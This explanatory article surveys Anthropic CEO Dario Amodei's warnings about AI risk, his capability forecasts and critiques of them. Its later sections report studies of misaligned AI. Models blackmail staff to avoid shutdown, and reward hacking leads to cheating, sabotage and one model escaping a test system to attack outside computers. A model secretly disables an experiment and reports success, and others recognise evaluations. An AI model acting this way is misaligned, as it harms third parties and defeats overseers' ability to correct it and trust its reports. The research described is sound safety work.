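# Dario Amodei's warnings that badly handled AI could endanger humanity

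## Who Dario Amodei is and what he has warned about

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2023 he has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe if companies develop it too fast or the world manages it badly. He has made this case to the US Senate, in long essays, on television and, in September 2026, before the United Nations Security Council.

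### From biology to Anthropic

Amodei studied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate at Princeton on the physics of neural circuits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. His motive is partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he survived an early-stage cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago.

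In 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how learning systems can cause accidents, for example by finding a loophole in the way their developers score them. He joined OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, that same year and became its vice president of research. According to Techdatorom (2025), he left because of disagreements over safety. In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI colleagues.

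Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the technology he warns about. He argues that if careful people don't build it, humanity will lose the benefits or authoritarian states will get it first, but that rushing would be reckless. He favors a middle course he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic develops and publishes safety methods, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to adopt them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His evidence is largely his own experience of hiring. He also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. His job gives him a stake in how people respond to his warnings, and critics have accused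 Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would suit it.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Such a model can work as an AI agent, taking actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and society intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

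In his warnings, Amodei distinguishes between two ways AI can do harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Loss of control, which he also calls "autonomy risks", means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, a model that follows every instruction will also obey terrorists, but training it to refuse them may not prevent it from pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

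Two incidents that Veiga (2026) describes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* show the difference. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, which is misuse. In July 2026 it disclosed that three of its own models had gone beyond their assigned task during testing and hacked into three outside organisations. People often say such a model has "gone rogue". The incident still fell far short of a full loss of control, because Anthropic could stop the tests and study what had happened.

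### The warnings in order

- May 2023: Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to Veiga, among them Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.
- July 2023: He told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might, within two or three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.
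- January 2026: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sorted the dangers into five kinds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to jar others and provoke a public debate.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that serious cyber risks had arrived, that biological ones might soon follow and that loss of control might not be far behind. He asked for compulsory safety tests, with power for the government to block a model that fails.
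- 12 September 2026: In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called on the industry to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm, meaning a large number of AI agents acting together, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
- 13 September 2026: In a television interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), he called the exponential rate of AI development a "warning sign".
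- 23 September 2026: He told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all humanity. He presented it as a global opportunity as well as a global threat, according to n-tv's *Anthropic-Chef warnt vor KI als "Risiko für gesamte Menschheit"* (2026).
- November 2026: In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he outlined a law for frontier AI. It would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress feeds on itself.

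### Five kinds of risk

The January essay is the fullest statement of Amodei's fears. He begins by defining "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use everything available to a person working at a computer. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further.

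He then asks the reader to take the image literally. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, each of them more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and that it takes ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? Amodei gives five answers:

1. Autonomy risks. The country may have aims of its own, and the means to impose them on everyone else.
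2. Misuse for destruction. The country does as it is told, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists put some of its people to work.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a company controls the country and uses it to dominate the world.
4. Economic disruption. The country is peaceful, but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
5. Indirect effects. The new technology and wealth that the country produces change the world so fast that they destabilise it.

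Obedient AI removes only the first of these dangers, and AI that poses no security threat at all still leaves the last two.

### Jobs and wealth

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he defends the forecast at length in the January essay. Some critics thought he meant that AI was already destroying jobs, and he agreed that it probably was not. Others said he had committed the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

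He begins his answer with farming, where early machines made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, so they stay employed. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly all of the work, and by then workers could move to factories.

Amodei expects AI to break this pattern because it is advancing faster than people can retrain. It also covers so many mental skills at once that a junior employee who loses a job in finance cannot count on finding a similar one in law or consulting, and AI may be just as good at whatever new jobs appear. In many fields it seems to progress from matching weak workers to matching strong ones, so it may first displace the people least able to do something harder. The remaining tenth may not last either, because developers look for a model's weaknesses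 and train the next model to overcome them.

He accepts the objection that firms may adopt AI slowly, which is why he allows up to five years for the job losses while expecting powerful AI sooner. People may move to physical work, but he thinks AI will speed up robotics as well. He is less sure about jobs that depend on a human touch, though he doubts there are enough of them.

The most theoretical objection comes from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small costs of dealing with people could wipe out the gain, and that even if they didn't, human wages might be very low. His point about wages is the stronger one, because comparative advantage implies that some trade is worthwhile but not that people will earn enough to live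 on.

The five-year forecast runs until 2030 and will be hard to score. Amodei writes of jobs that AI could "displace" in one passage and of jobs "being disrupted" in another, and a job can be disrupted without disappearing.

His second economic worry is concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of US economic output. Amodei puts the modern equivalent at $600 billion and notes that Elon Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, had already passed that before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. He thinks democracy depends partly on the economy needing its population, which gives ordinary citizens leverage over their governments. They would lose that leverage if AI did the work.

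Amodei's first remedy is better data on which jobs AI is replacing. He then suggests ways to slow the losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. If demand for labour falls permanently, he expects many people to need long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He describes most of these measures as ways to gain time.

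### Indirect effects and purpose

The fifth category is a catch-all for what might go wrong even if everything else goes well. Amodei presents his examples as guesses. Fast progress in biology could greatly lengthen lives or raise human intelligence, but an attempt to make people smarter might also make them less stable or hungrier for power. AI could also make daily life worse without attacking anyone. People might become addicted to it, join a religion that an AI invented, or let an AI direct everything they do and live pleasantly but without freedom.

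The third example is loss of purpose. If AI is better than everyone at everything, people may struggle to find meaning in what they do. Amodei is fairly hopeful here. He argues that purpose has never depended on being the best at something, and that society has to break the link between a person's economic value and their self-worth. In June he said that meaning was ultimately more important than income and that policy could not supply it directly. He does not explain how society would break the link, and of all his claims this one has the least evidence for or against it.

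### How strong the warning is

In his best-known warning, Amodei told the Security Council that "if managed poorly," AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*. He gave no probability. In the January essay he wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood", that AI might advance far more slowly than he imagined, and that the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

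He also rejects the label "doomer," which critics give him more than any other. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By "doomerism" he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks misalignment is a real danger, but he does not accept that theory alone shows it is inevitable or even probable.

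Amodei describes benefits as large as the dangers. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. According to CBS News, he has also said that it could prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan, and he speaks of a "compressed 21st century" in which AI works with the best scientists to make medicine advance ten times as fast. Most of his case for continuing to build AI rests on these hopes, which, like his warnings, are forecasts.

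The condition has stayed the same since January, but Amodei's view of what good management requires has become much stricter. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, and favoured limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. By June he wanted binding regulation modelled on aviation's, and thought AI might later become a threat to humanity and not only to public safety. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He still opposes a halt, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

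## When he expects AI to surpass human experts, and how his forecasts have fared

All of Amodei's warnings depend on his forecast that AI will outperform experts at almost everything within a few years. If that were decades away, governments could work out rules as the dangers appeared. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a full country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

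### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei's term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could do for humanity, and he repeated the definition in January 2026. It describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. The model works on its own and can run as millions of fast copies. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could also order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable humans, and in theory it could design robots for its own use. The number of copies matches what Amodei expected computer clusters to be able to run by about 2027, and he suggests that developers might train groups of copies for particular tasks.

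Some of these abilities are much easier to check than others. Mathematicians can establish whether an AI has proved an open theorem, but readers may disagree about whether a novel is extremely good. Amodei doesn't say which other fields are "relevant" or how many make up "most". People could therefore argue for years about whether powerful AI had arrived, which makes any forecast of its date hard to score.

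At ten times human speed, a copy would finish a year of desk work in about five weeks, and at a hundred times, in under four days. But it could not make cells grow faster in a dish, and Amodei accepts that the physical world or slow software may slow the copies down. On his definition, powerful AI would therefore transform programming and mathematics sooner than medicine.

### The national security adviser's view

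Amodei illustrates this definition with an imaginary "country of geniuses in a datacenter," and his numbers are fairly restrained. The definition allows for copies that think a hundred times faster than people, but he gives the country of 50 million only a tenfold advantage over everyone else.

In Amodei's scenario, a national security adviser would have to assess the new country's capabilities before knowing its motives. The geniuses might be completely obedient, or they might have strange and alien aims. He thinks a competent official's report would probably call the situation "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He considers it absurd to shrug at such a report, and he thinks many US policymakers are doing just that.

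Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect. A country that appeared overnight would give its neighbours no time to prepare, whereas AI improves in stages, inside companies that governments can regulate and in buildings that need electricity. The adviser would have had years of warning and several ways to intervene. The analogy may also understate the danger, because fifty million people would disagree with one another and some would report a plot, while millions of copies of one model could all share the same flaw. The thought experiment helps explain why powerful AI would be a security problem, but it gives no reason to think that powerful AI is close. Amodei relies on two other arguments for that.

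### Steady improvement

Amodei begins with scaling laws, regularities in how AI models improve as developers use more computing power, or "compute", to train them. He and his co-founders were among the first to document these laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which he cites, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used for training. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times as much by about 21 percent.

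Amodei describes the laws more broadly. In January he wrote that with more compute and more training tasks, AI gets predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill his company can measure. In June he wrote that the laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. The 2020 paper doesn't establish either claim. A small drop in loss may come with a large gain in some skill or hardly any, and each further 11 percent drop requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Progress has looked exponential over time because companies have kept multiplying their compute and using it more efficiently, and they may not be able to do that indefinitely.

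The progress in models' abilities is better evidence for him. He said that four years before his speech to the UN Security Council, AI could barely write a line of code or solve a high school mathematics problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). In January he observed that every few months the public decides either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the models keep improving smoothly. He argues that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He concedes that it may not continue, but thinks a ten-year record is some evidence that it will. It is, but it doesn't show at what point on the curve a model will overtake the best biologist or the best lawyer.

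According to *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, 龙's Chinese-language account of Amodei's September interview with CBS, he described the growth of AI as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and said that the world was at the bend where the curve steepens. He admitted that even he had not appreciated what such fast progress would feel like. An exponential curve has no actual bend, because it grows by the same proportion in every period, and the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. If progress has sped up, as Amodei now believes, steady doubling can't fully explain it.

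### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei attributes the speed-up to recursive self-improvement. Each model writes code and runs experiments for the engineers building its successor, helping them finish sooner. The successor does more of this work and does it better, so the next model arrives sooner still. In January he wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that the loop was accelerating month by month. By September he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation.

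A loop of this kind can stall. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, a model that wrote all of it instantly would at most double the pace of research, because the researcher would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and make sense of the results. Chips are another constraint, since a laboratory that comes up with more ideas still has a limited number of computers to test them on. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the rest of the researcher's job and find ways to learn more from each experiment.

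In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. This large change supports Amodei's claim that something new is happening. But the researcher in the example would also work twice as quickly with just a perfect coding assistant, so the finding doesn't show that AI is close to building its successor alone.

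### His forecasts and their outcomes

Amodei has put dates on particular dangers, such as biological attacks within two or three years of July 2023 and a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. His best-known forecast about general capability dates from February 2025, when he was in Paris for a summit on AI. In his written statement on the summit, he said AI would surpass human experts possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. A year later, in *The Day After AGI* (2026), a debate with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked whether he still stood by 2026 or 2027, which was a firmer version of the forecast than his own. He replied that exact timing was always hard to know, but that he didn't expect to be far off.

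He made his most testable forecast a month after Paris, when he predicted how much of the world's code AI would soon be writing. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, which published the conversation as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Date and source | Forecast | Latest date for judging it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
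| February 2025, Paris, as Beddoes put it in *The Day After AGI* | By 2026 or 2027, AI can do anything a person can, "at the level of a Nobel laureate", in many fields | End of 2027 | Open |
| March 2025, CFR | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too early for software in general |
| March 2025, CFR | AI may be writing essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Too early for software in general |
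| January 2026, Amodei | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2028 | Open |
| January 2026, the same essay | One to two years until "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next" | January 2028 | Open |
| June 2026, Amodei | Powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | June 2028 | Open |
| September 2026, UN, paraphrased by Stanciuc | A country of geniuses if progress holds for one or two years, maybe less | September 2028 | Open |

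The forecasts about code are the only ones whose dates have passed. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In January 2026, ten months after making them, he wrote that AI was writing "much of the code" at Anthropic, and in June he wrote that it was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Neither statement claims 90 percent, and AI companies are probably among the quickest to adopt their own products, so he was too early about programming as a whole. He was right about the direction, and closer than most people would have guessed, since by January some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all of their coding to AI.

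Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI can't be scored yet, but they can be compared to see whether he keeps postponing the date. The latest date in his forecasts moved from the end of 2027, in the Paris forecast, to September 2028, in the UN speech. It moved about nine months in the nineteen months between the two. If he had kept saying that powerful AI was two years away, it would have moved nineteen months.

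Amodei's forecasts are hard to refute because he hedges them. In January he saw only a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few. If it doesn't exist at the end of 2028, he can point to those words, and he would not be plainly wrong until 2030. He has also since asked the industry to slow down, and if it does, powerful AI may arrive late for that reason.

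### Evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier AI, published a report on the acceleration of AI research and development. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted it among that week's three big stories in *AI #194*. Faster research fits Amodei's impression that progress sped up in 2026, but it would not by itself confirm his explanation, because research can also speed up when companies hire more people or buy more chips.

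Mathematics offers a more direct test, because proving unsolved theorems is one of the abilities Amodei listed in his definition. AI can now clearly do this. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mowshowitz adds that other AI proofs have kept coming rapidly and that Google has begun to produce them too.

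Mathematics may be an unusually favourable field for AI. A computer can check a proof immediately, so a model can try repeatedly without waiting, whereas a biologist has to run an experiment. On the day of Amodei's UN speech, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with features like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though Amodei described the finding as preliminary. His definition covers most relevant fields, so AI that is superhuman at proofs but merely useful in the laboratory would not meet it.

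Some outside forecasters have named dates close to Amodei's. In "AI 2027", a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Both forecasts rely on AI building better AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it through different reasoning.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is in one respect more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that within a year, without a slowdown, someone could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Zvi (2026), wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

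AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that full automation was still decades away. That would give governments time to pass and revise several generations of laws. However, Erdil was speaking well before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

This evidence makes Amodei's premise much more credible than it was when he spoke in Paris. The dates remain uncertain, mainly because nobody has shown that AI can take over the parts of research that have no automatic check.

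### The odds that things go badly

In a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Longterm Wiki's *Dario Amodei* records the same range. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

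Amodei was answering a slightly different question from the one VandeHei had asked, because things could go really, really badly without everyone dying. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a disaster that ends society. His 2023 estimate covered failures of the AI itself, misuse by people, organisations or nations, and conflicts that AI provokes between them, so it was not an estimate of loss of control alone.

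This makes his number hard to compare with other people's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set it beside the 10 to 20 percent given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent. Hinton was estimating the chance of human extinction. Amodei's 25 percent covers more outcomes, so he could be less worried about extinction than Hinton and still give the higher number. His two percentages also add up to 100, so they don't allow for a mixed outcome. They are best read as a rough statement that disaster is a serious possibility but success is more likely.

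In November 2026, Amodei gave practical reasons for rejecting the idea of a fixed chance of disaster. Whether terrorists can use a model to build a weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI can also help defend against AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

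In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, though limited. Careful developers obviously run smaller risks than careless ones, but care may not make the risk very small, because alignment might be too hard for even the most careful company to solve in time. Amodei's argument also works better for humanity as a whole than for any one part of it. Anthropic can choose its own safeguards but not those of its rivals, and ordinary citizens have very little say over any company's safeguards, so the risk may seem to them largely a matter of chance.

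Forecasters can give odds without treating them as fixed by stating which choices the odds assume. Christiano, for example, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if developers proceed as fast as they can. Amodei attached no such condition to his 25 percent, so it combines his view of how dangerous the technology is with his guess about how well people will handle it.

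## Loss of control: how he thinks AI systems could turn against people

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks whether a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could overpower everyone else and whether it would try. He discusses its ability briefly and focuses on its motives.

### Whether software could take over the world

Some of the AI copies might write software or break into computers, while others design machines, make allies or practise statecraft. Amodei thinks they would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world, by force or through influence, if for some reason they chose to. He points out that people feared the same of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and that the copies together would be far more capable than either.

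The best counterargument he knows is that software has no body. He answers that the copies could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build their own robots. They may not need robots, because people already do much of their work for others they have never met, and an AI could pay people to act for it or manipulate them into doing so.

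Hiring people is the more convincing answer, because it requires no new inventions. But an AI that relied on people would need them to keep cooperating, and some would go to the police. Until robots could run power stations and chip factories, it would also need people to keep its computers working.

### The two positions he rejects

Some people think AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because developers train it to do what people ask. They argue that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering its owner, because nothing would give it the impulse. Amodei believes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun holds this view.

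Amodei replies that AI models have already done many things their developers did not want, such as flattering users, deceiving them, developing obsessions and cheating by hacking the software that sets their tasks. He compares training to growing something rather than building it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, reports Amodei's admission that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The vacuum cleaner is also a poor comparison because a language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of lies and revenge and is therefore an obvious source of bad impulses.

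At the other extreme are people who think training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. Amodei sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. A few strategies help with nearly all of these goals, and one of the most useful is to gain as much power as possible.
3. The model therefore learns either to want power or to reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power.
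4. The real world is just another task to the model, so it seeks power there too, at people's expense.

He says this argument goes back at least 20 years, and he thinks its supporters mistake a vague story about incentives for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. He says this argument assumes that a model has a single narrow goal and will pursue it by whatever means work best.

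Anthropic's researchers have found that training works in a messier way. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of human work and picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas". Developers then shape its behavior in post-training, which Amodei thinks mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a wholly new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. A trainee accountant, for example, learns to reduce a client's tax bill without forging receipts.

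### His middle position

Amodei's own argument is much less theoretical. He says models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and more so as developers train models to carry out longer tasks. Some of it will also be destructive, at first towards individuals and later, as models become more capable, perhaps towards humanity as a whole. He thinks people can see that this could happen without predicting exactly how.

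He gives several examples. A model that has read many stories about AI rebelling might come to expect itself to rebel. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and that it wins by eliminating every other player. Training might give it a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person. It could also seek power because it enjoys being an evil mastermind, as some people do, rather than as a calculated means to some other goal.

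These examples are guesses, and some are far-fetched. Amodei's case doesn't depend on any one of them, which makes it robust but also hard to refute. If Anthropic proved that no model would mistake life for a video game, he could reasonably reply that many other possibilities remain. The argument also doesn't show how likely a disaster is. It establishes that the risk is real, and he claims little more for it.

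He compares AI with people. Nearly everyone learns not to hurt others, but a few people cause terrible harm because of how their brains developed, how others treated them, or some grievance. An AI whose training went wrong could be like one of those people, but far more powerful.

Amodei doubts that well-behaved AIs could restrain a bad one the way people help restrain dangerous members of society. AI companies use similar training methods, so their models may fail in similar ways, and the whole industry may end up relying on a handful of underlying models. A few bad copies could also do great damage in areas where attack is easier than defence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that people balance one another partly because each person can be in only one place and has limited abilities, whereas an AI with more hardware can run more copies of itself.

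### The "inevitably" headline

Amodei wrote that he disagreed with the idea that misalignment was "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". The Indian magazine Business Today attributed nearly the opposite view to him. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns AI could 'inevitably destroy humanity'* (Panda, 2026) reported that he warned about errors in training and said some trajectories could "lead to predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity".

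That quotation is inaccurate. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the power-seeking argument was "the intellectual basis of" such predictions, and he began to criticise them in the next sentence. Panda replaced those words with "lead to" inside the quotation marks, which turned a remark about other people's arguments into a warning about errors in training. The headline also left out the word "predictions". Other coverage was more accurate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) described him as no fan of "doomerism".

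### The blackmail tests

Amodei cites experiments to show that misaligned behaviour is more than a theory. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. In another, researchers told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Other companies' models often did the same.

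Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from pre-training and that post-training failed to remove it. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, and the good behaviour they learned there didn't carry over when they worked as agents.

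Training a model on scenarios like the test, using only responses in which it had behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When researchers rewrote the responses so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

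In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to follow. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. This gives some support to Amodei's suggestion that science fiction could teach a model to rebel, because it suggests that training text about AI affects a model's behavior. But the researchers used the stories and documents together, so the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

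A model with a perfect score on the blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic accepts that its checks can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### The model that learned to cheat

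One of Amodei's examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Sometimes a model earns the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic told Claude not to do this but trained it on tasks where it could. Amodei writes that after cheating, Claude decided it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways.

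Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it got the chance, because this would help the company understand its training tasks. The model still cheated, but since it had been told to, cheating no longer gave it a reason to think badly of itself.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026), two researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced both results in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a correct answer would fail. They also hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. The models that learned to cheat ended up doing so nearly every time, and they did worse on alignment tests, which included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change, and neither did models that cheated after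 the researchers had told them it was acceptable.

Cheating therefore does damage in models other than Claude. The remedy is less reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which it made no measurable difference. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), found that the remedy may also hide the problem. Models that were trained on bad behaviour while being told it was acceptable went on to pass the usual tests. But prompts that merely resembled the original instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the training was more like Anthropic's.

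The same team showed how easily a test can miss this kind of fault. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

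Amodei's explanation, that the model comes to see itself as bad, may be too simple. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models' answers then favoured cheating, including in their own work, so learning to cheat should have done their self-image little harm. But after learning to cheat, they became even more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. A model's statements about its values may be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

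In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported a test closer to real conditions. Its researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its closed test system and attacked other companies' computers. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly.

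### Models that suspect a test

Amodei thinks the tests that AI companies run before releasing a model are a weak defence against dangerous models, because a misaligned model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did recognise some of Anthropic's alignment tests. When the company's researchers altered the inner workings of a test model to make it "believe" that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

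Later evidence is more mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from several companies in an invented AI laboratory whose staff were about to run an experiment that the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it did so secretly, for instance by disabling part of the experiment and reporting that all had gone well. Only one other model interfered secretly, and only once. Many of the others interfered but told the staff.

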